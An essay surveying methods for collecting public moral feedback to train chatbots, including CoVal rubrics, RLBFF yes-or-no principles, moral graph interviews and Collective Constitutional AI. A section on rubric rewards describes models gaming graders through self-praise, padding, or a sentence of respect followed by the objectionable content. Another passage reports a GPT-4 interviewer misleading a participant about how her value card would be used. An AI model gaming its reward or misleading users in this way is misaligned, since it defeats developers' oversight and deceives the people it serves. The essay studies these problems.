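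After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant. Asking would have been useful because someone can approve of a response to one prompt without accepting a general rule based on it. The company gives the example of people who judge a request for erotica without considering children's safety. They might have changed their minds if they had seen the rule and its other consequences.

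### Turning ratings into a score

The criteria from this study later became a public dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used language models to remove entries that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, or that only expressed approval, such as "I like this". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version, the core, has up to four compatible criteria for each prompt.

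In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds to its score:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If a participant writes a criterion and is the only person to rate it, a rating of 9 contributes 9. A criterion's weight rises slowly with the number of raters, so it takes 81 raters to give it three times the weight it would have with one. The developer adds up the contributions and divides the total by the highest achievable score.

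Three invented criteria for the diagnosis case show the effect:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the father would want | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Does not lecture the daughter | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Supplies a cover story | −4 | 16 | −8 |

Response C asks about the father and doesn't lecture, so it gets all 21 possible points. Response A supplies the cover story but doesn't lecture, so it gets 9 − 8 = 1 point. Response B, the refusal, lectures and meets none of the criteria, so it gets 0. The cover story beats the refusal because one participant's objection to lecturing is worth more points than 16 people's objection to the cover story. Without that participant's criterion, the refusal would outscore the cover story.

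In CoVal, only the participant who wrote a new criterion rated it, so we don't know whether the other participants agreed that the chatbot shouldn't lecture. Prompts have about 15 criteria on average. If everyone who reviewed a prompt saw the same six ready-made criteria, roughly nine of the 15 have a single rating. A second round, in which other participants rated the new criteria, would show which ones had wider support.

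Averaging can also hide disagreement about criteria that many people rated. Suppose eight participants give 8 to a criterion that the chatbot should take a clear position, while eight others give it −8. The average is 0, so the criterion has no effect on the score, just as if all 16 had been indifferent. Readers can find such splits in the published ratings, but a model trained on the score would learn nothing about them.

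### What the short version leaves out

To produce the core, a language model rewrites negative criteria as positive ones and merges criteria that repeat the same idea. It then looks for the highest-rated criteria that don't conflict, and people review the result. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this process often favours the dominant views among their participants.

It can also remove the moral part of the feedback. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes a criterion, rated positively on average, that the response should clearly object to such discrimination on moral grounds, and another positively rated criterion that the tone should be neutral and non-judgmental. The core includes neither. Its four criteria are that the chatbot should warn about legal risks,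 challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage advertising for men only. A response could meet all four without saying that discrimination is wrong.

Something similar happened with a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary. The core leaves out religion but includes a request for simple analogies. Selecting compatible criteria seems to favour advice on style and evidence, which fewer people dispute. The full version is therefore a better starting point for a developer who wants to learn about moral disagreement.

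### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants. The test covered 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's favourite response from the first study and two rewrites of it by a language model, one intended to meet more of the criteria and the other only to be clearer and more helpful.

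People chose the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. This was true for both versions of the dataset and for both returning and new participants. The researchers compare this figure with how often two people who judged the same pair chose the same response. That is a better comparison than 100%, because no score can match both people when they disagree. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, two of them chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a score that always favoured the majority's choice would be right 70% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also found limited agreement between people when they judged more ordinary chatbot responses.

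Combining everyone's rankings for a prompt removes much of this individual variation. The scores put two responses in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time with the full version and 76% with the core, compared with 50% by chance. So the criteria predict group preferences reasonably well, at least for these responses.

The criteria did less well on the four original responses, at 61% for the full version and 58% for the core. This is surprising, because the people who ranked those responses had written many of the criteria after reading the responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differ too much for a direct comparison. But the original responses covered a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to predict, since the follow-up study found that larger differences in score were easier to predict. Perhaps participants in the follow-up liked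 the rewritten answers partly because they were fuller, and fuller answers also tend to meet more criteria.

Someone also has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. In one prompt, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A core criterion requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5 Chat gets the point in the published scoring, although its answer mainly recommends kindness and leaves a blank for the family's own belief. A stricter reader would have marked the criterion as unmet. Rubrics still leave some room for interpretation, though less than Clifford and colleagues found in general principles.

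Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare existing models, not to train one. They suggest using it in controlled training experiments, but no results from such an experiment seem to have been published yet. The dataset shows that members of the public can write usable criteria for contested prompts, but it is still unknown whether a model trained on those criteria would behave more as people want.

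### Yes-or-no principles as rewards

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained models on criteria taken from people's comments, though most of the criteria were not moral. Their format, binary flexible feedback, records a yes or no for whether a response meets a particular principle. They prefer this to a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. They also consider it more natural to judge one response at a time than to compare two, since people who review a restaurant online seldom compare it with another.

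The researchers used a public dataset of about 41,000 pairs of responses, in which more than 7,000 people had written comments, up to three for each response. A language model listed the principles behind each comment and marked whether the response met them, so reviewers didn't have to fill in any yes-or-no answers. The model also had to quote the supporting words, and a program rejected the principle if the quotation didn't resemble anything in the comment. When three volunteers checked 126 of the results, their majority verdict matched the model's 88.9% of the time.

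This format suits comments that mix praise and criticism. For example, the model might turn "This is too preachy, and she has a right to know" into "avoidance of preaching: no" and "respect for the mother's rights: yes".

Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model that receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts yes or no. The reward is the logarithm of the odds:

reward = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

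If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The reward is 0 at 50% and negative below that. They compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices between the same responses.

| Test of reward models | Trained on choices | Trained on yes-or-no principles |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| RM-Bench, easy comparisons | 89.2% | 85.5% |
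| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% |

The comparison favored the new model, because the researchers gave it a suitable principle for each part of a test, and the Bradley-Terry model can't use one. When they gave it the same principle throughout, "accuracy of information", its scores fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model, but by a smaller margin.

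They also used the format to train a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model instead raised it to 47.5. For this experiment they used a slower reward model that reasons before it answers, which may account for part of the advantage.

A developer would have to change how this procedure handles disagreement before using it for moral feedback. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the same response had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and the most common words in those that remained were "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". The filter makes sense for such qualities, because a complaint that only one reviewer makes may well be a mistake. But suppose two reviewers object to the cover story because the father has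 a right to know, and a third approves of it because it spares him distress. The filter would probably discard all three reviewers' principles, even though two of them agree.

### How models exploit a fixed list

When a rubric is used as a reward, the model has an incentive to meet the criteria in the easiest way. Developers usually give each criterion a weight, and another language model, the grader, marks it as met or unmet. The reward is calculated by adding the weights of the criteria the response meets, subtracting any penalties, and dividing the result by the highest possible total.

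*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to list what a good response should contain and forget to list what it should avoid. In one example, the criterion for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide is that the response should mention limewater turning milky. A response that does so gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant chemistry. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a model learned to add self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which the grader often accepted as true. A chatbot could similarly open with a sentence about how much it respects the father's rights and then supply the cover story.

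Their results suggest that a model can also gain rubric points by writing longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rubrics and had a language model judge its answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed criteria from a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed criteria from people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
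| Criteria from people, plus new ones added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

With fixed criteria from people, the ordinary win rate rose by more than 16 points, but the adjusted rate didn't improve. The model had apparently learned to write longer answers that covered more of the list. Still, criteria from people worked better than criteria from a language model on seven of nine measures across all the tests.

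The last row shows the remedy Rezaei and colleagues propose. During training, a language model compares responses from the current chatbot with responses from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. The developer adds these to the rubric before the next update. Many of them penalise tricks, such as listing far more details than necessary. Criteria produced by inspecting one response at a time were less useful, raising the win rate only to 48.1%.

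They support this with a proof that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that a response's quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria. That assumption doesn't fit moral views about many responses taken together, such as the view that sons and daughters should be treated equally, so adding criteria to a rubric for a single response wouldn't capture them.

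The new criteria also came from a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and no person judged the new responses. If a chatbot started adding legal warnings to every question about family, o3-mini would classify that as either a useful addition or a way of gaming the rubric. For moral feedback, a developer could instead show people the same pair of responses and ask which difference matters.

Other projects generate whole rubrics without asking for reasons. For *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model derive criteria by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, and kept those consistent with the recorded preference. Their reward model beat strong models of similar size by 8.4%. *RubricHub* (2026) presents about 110,000 machine-generated rubrics and reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with them outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench, a test of answers about health.

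These methods are much cheaper than collecting explanations, and they clearly work for instructions and medical questions. But checking criteria against the recorded preference has the same limit as in the inverse method. Both "more detailed" and "less dismissive" fit the choice about the flurk, and only the reviewer knew which was the real reason. A developer could have a language model propose several criteria that fit a choice, then ask the reviewer to pick the one they meant. This would add a few seconds to each choice. The ready-made criteria in OpenAI's study come close to this, although Hitzig and colleagues warn that such suggestions may influence what people say next, or fail to bring up concerns specific to the prompt.

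## Can people state their values directly, in interviews or by voting on statements?

A developer can ask people about their values directly, rather than asking them to pick a reason for preferring one of two responses. For example, the developer could ask what a chatbot should take into account when a daughter wants to hide her father's cancer from him. People can answer in an interview, or they can write general statements and vote on each other's. Others can then read and dispute what they said. But somebody still has to turn their words into training data, which can change the meaning.

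### An interview that ends in a card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview method called moral graph elicitation. It defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, excluding anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, and may also look for a place that suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as part of a value. "Honesty" covers several values by this definition, because one person pays attention to the limits of the evidence and another to how a listener might misunderstand.

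They tried the method with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then asked what ChatGPT should consider when responding. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a card with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card. About 97% of participants finished with a card, and the process took a median of 15 minutes. A reviewer could make 90 pairwise comparisons in that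 time, at ten seconds each.

One published interview shows how much the interviewer, in this case GPT-4, can influence the result. A Christian participant first wrote that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because it would be murder. Asked about her own decisions, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant and wrote that she would have had an abortion then, but that her faith had since matured. GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When she refused again, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value without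 changing the card.

GPT-4's reply was misleading, because the interviews were meant to build a shared guide to how a chatbot should respond. The card also left out both of her firm convictions, that abortion is murder and that other religions are false. Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success because it replaced an ideological statement with a more personal value. But her belief that abortion is murder may be a sincere moral judgement that doesn't rest on a more basic value. If so, an interviewer that keeps looking for one will record a different view from hers, which other people may find easier to accept because it omits the disputed part.

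### Which value is wiser?

Participants also judged how the values relate to each other, because the cards don't show what to do when values conflict. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one in that context. The wiser value may capture what mattered about the other, or balance it with further concerns.

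In one story, a parent moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity after realising that both were meant to give the child a sense of achievement. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because both seemed important in their own way.

When most participants agree about a story, a program draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, which was developed to rank web pages by the links between them. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

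Suppose participants consider three values for the diagnosis case. Eighty of them judge "be honest but gentle" wiser than "explain the father's rights", and twenty others judge "find out what he would want" wiser than "be honest but gentle". With PageRank's usual settings, each value starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its score:

| Value | Votes as the wiser value | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
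| Explain the father's rights | 0 | 0.15 |
| Be honest but gentle | 80 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28 |
| Find out what he would want | 20 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39 |

The value with 20 votes wins because it inherits the support of the one with 80. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. They hope it finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. As evidence, they looked at 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers one value in one scenario, and only about 13 of the 60 participants expressed that value.

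The stories may also have influenced the votes, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by showing half of the participants the reverse story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also called that change wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

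### What the participants endorsed

After the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. When shown where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. The method also scored higher on every relevant question than two exercises in which 300 people each voted on written statements.

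These answers show that people liked the process and recognised themselves in the cards. They are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because people may readily accept a sympathetic description of themselves. The researchers merged nearly identical cards, so some participants ended up with a card based on somebody else's interview. When asked about these merged cards, 95% felt well represented. The program may have matched people well, or they may have been easy to please. Giving some participants a deliberately mismatched card would help to tell which.

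Another result is ambiguous in the same way. Participants saw value cards written for their own question and for the other two, and chose which values would be wise to apply to their question. They picked cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the values apply to new situations, but cards too broad to guide a particular response would produce the same result.

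The first report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes Republicans and Democrats who had chosen different values but agreed that a third was wiser. It attributes some of the agreement to asking a more abstract question, about what ChatGPT should take into account rather than exactly how it should respond. So two reviewers could both want the chatbot to consider the father's wishes and the daughter's fear, yet disagree about the cover story. None of the participants had used a model trained on the moral graph, and the report warns that their satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

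Nobody seems to have published such a model. The 2024 paper left training for later work and suggested that people or a language model could rate responses by how well they follow the leading card for each context. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, train a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result, but the grant's final report gives no findings. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where the researchers work, lists a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress on an undated project page.

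The closest thing to a result is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model from 2024. The institute trained it on synthetic conversations, using a language model to identify what deserved attention in each situation. The model marks the parts of its answers that a particular value inspired, which makes them easier to check. Its documentation doesn't mention the 500 participants, so the institute used this way of writing values down to train a model, but apparently not the values these people stated.

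### Voting on general statements

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on rules for a chatbot and could add their own after voting on enough of them. The researchers supplied 21 examples to show what a suitable rule looked like.

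Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant. They removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do. The statement still expresses a moral view, and it would matter for a current AI agent that can send emails.

To choose among the rest, a program sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

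score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second, and 95% of the first but 40% of the second agree with a statement. About 77% of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic used for Claude at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed, for example, about 85% support in both groups, or unanimous support in one and 72% in the other.

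*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter, because either group can block a statement that most participants support. But a small minority spread across both groups can't block anything. The method also leaves out statements the groups disagree on, so a developer gets little guidance on the questions that divide people most.

The researchers then reworded the statements to fit Anthropic's training method. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but the new wording sets a stronger requirement. Someone who wants a respectful chatbot doesn't necessarily want it to be as respectful as possible at the expense of candour.

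About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
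| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from human comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating from human comparisons | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale, as in chess. A 22-point gap means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The paper's text calls the measure harmlessness, but one table labels it "harmfulness", which would make the public model the safer one.

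The public model was less biased than the other model in all nine categories of a social bias test. It was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the opinions of every American political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. These differences fit the public's emphasis on facts and impartiality.

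Because the constitution was the only difference between the models, the experiment is good evidence that statements from the public can change how a chatbot behaves. It doesn't show that the model follows those statements. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow any specific principle in their constitution.

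Some of the principles are also too vague to test. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which could describe either the cover story or the refusal. Clearer principles can conflict, as honesty and helpfulness do in the diagnosis case. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so people could approve both principles without deciding which matters more.

This vagueness may do little harm if the aim is only to prevent obviously bad behaviour. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control, which dilemmas need. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what an abstract principle would mean in practice. CoVal's criteria are less abstract because people wrote them for particular prompts.

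### Interviews tested on new judgements

An interview can also cover particular cases, and a developer can then test whether the answers predict what the person thinks about other cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model question people about their preferences, including when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model asked open questions or made up borderline cases, then used the answers to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

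The answers were often more informative than instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also said that answering the questions took less effort than either task, and that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is both an advantage and a risk for moral feedback, because a question about whether the thief's children are hungry may remind someone of a concern they already had or introduce one they wouldn't otherwise have used.

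*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turns a conversation into a reward model. A language model shows someone examples of an AI agent's behaviour, asks for criticism and helps them work out what they want. A second language model then reads the conversation and judges new behaviour as that person would. Each person has their own "verbal reward model", so their views aren't merged with anyone else's.

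In studies with 30 participants, reflective conversations made these judgements 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a version without the reflection. The sample is small, but the test is more demanding than asking people whether they feel well represented, because someone can like a card that predicts their judgements badly. The developer must still decide what the chatbot should do when two people's reward models conflict.

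### Stating priorities before choosing

Flanigan and Si propose combining statements with choices in a method called priority-aware learning. A developer first asks people for their priorities, in text and through structured questions, then uses the answers to interpret their later choices. In one of their examples, someone's priorities in a runaway trolley dilemma are to save as many people as possible and to save family members. If she then can't choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving her mother, the developer can recognise a conflict between her stated priorities, whereas her indecision would look like noise if the developer had only her choices.

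Stated priorities also tell the developer which questions to ask. In their earlier example of handing out two goods, comparisons about one good at a time hid a person's concern for equal shares and revealed only a slight preference for a relative. If the person first mentions equality, the developer knows to ask about both goods together. With w as the weight on equality, the two main options are worth:

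both goods to the relative = 1 − w

one good each = w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

The second is larger whenever w is above one third. A person who chooses equal shares therefore gives equality at least a third of the weight.

A list of priorities could also help developers choose questions efficiently, since the methods for doing so usually assume that the developer already knows what might matter. But the list will be incomplete if people forget a priority or don't like to admit one. Someone who mentions only equality but keeps favouring relatives would then seem to be answering carelessly. The developer could show her the pattern and ask about it before dismissing her answers as noise.

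### Values that people endorse but do not follow

People may also state values that they don't live by. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their cards are hard to fake, because someone who has never acted on a value won't know what to pay attention to. Asking for that detail probably makes it harder to repeat a slogan. But the interviewer can't check people's stories, and it may ask about someone they admire instead of their own conduct, in which case the card can describe the person they would like to be.

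What people say they value can be a useful guide even when they act differently. The user who liked an answer that took her side against her brother later regretted it, and a stated belief in fairness would have been a better guide than her thumbs-up. The Christian participant likewise thought her present view was wiser than the choice she would once have made.

On the other hand, people can easily endorse honesty in general without having imagined the conversation in which the father learns that he has cancer. Their judgement of that case may show that honesty matters less to them than they thought, or that they meant something narrower by it.

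People can read a card or a statement and object to what the developer has recorded, which they can't do with a reward model's score. But they also need to be able to correct the record. The Christian participant found the mistake in her card and objected more than once, without getting it changed. In the voting experiment, participants could reject a statement or propose another, but they couldn't edit one that was nearly right.

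People also need to check how a model will apply their words. Someone might approve a card about respecting the father's right to decide, then discover that the card favours the cover story if he once asked never to hear such news. A developer could show each person a few responses that their card would favour, including some in unusual cases like this one, and let them revise the wording before training.
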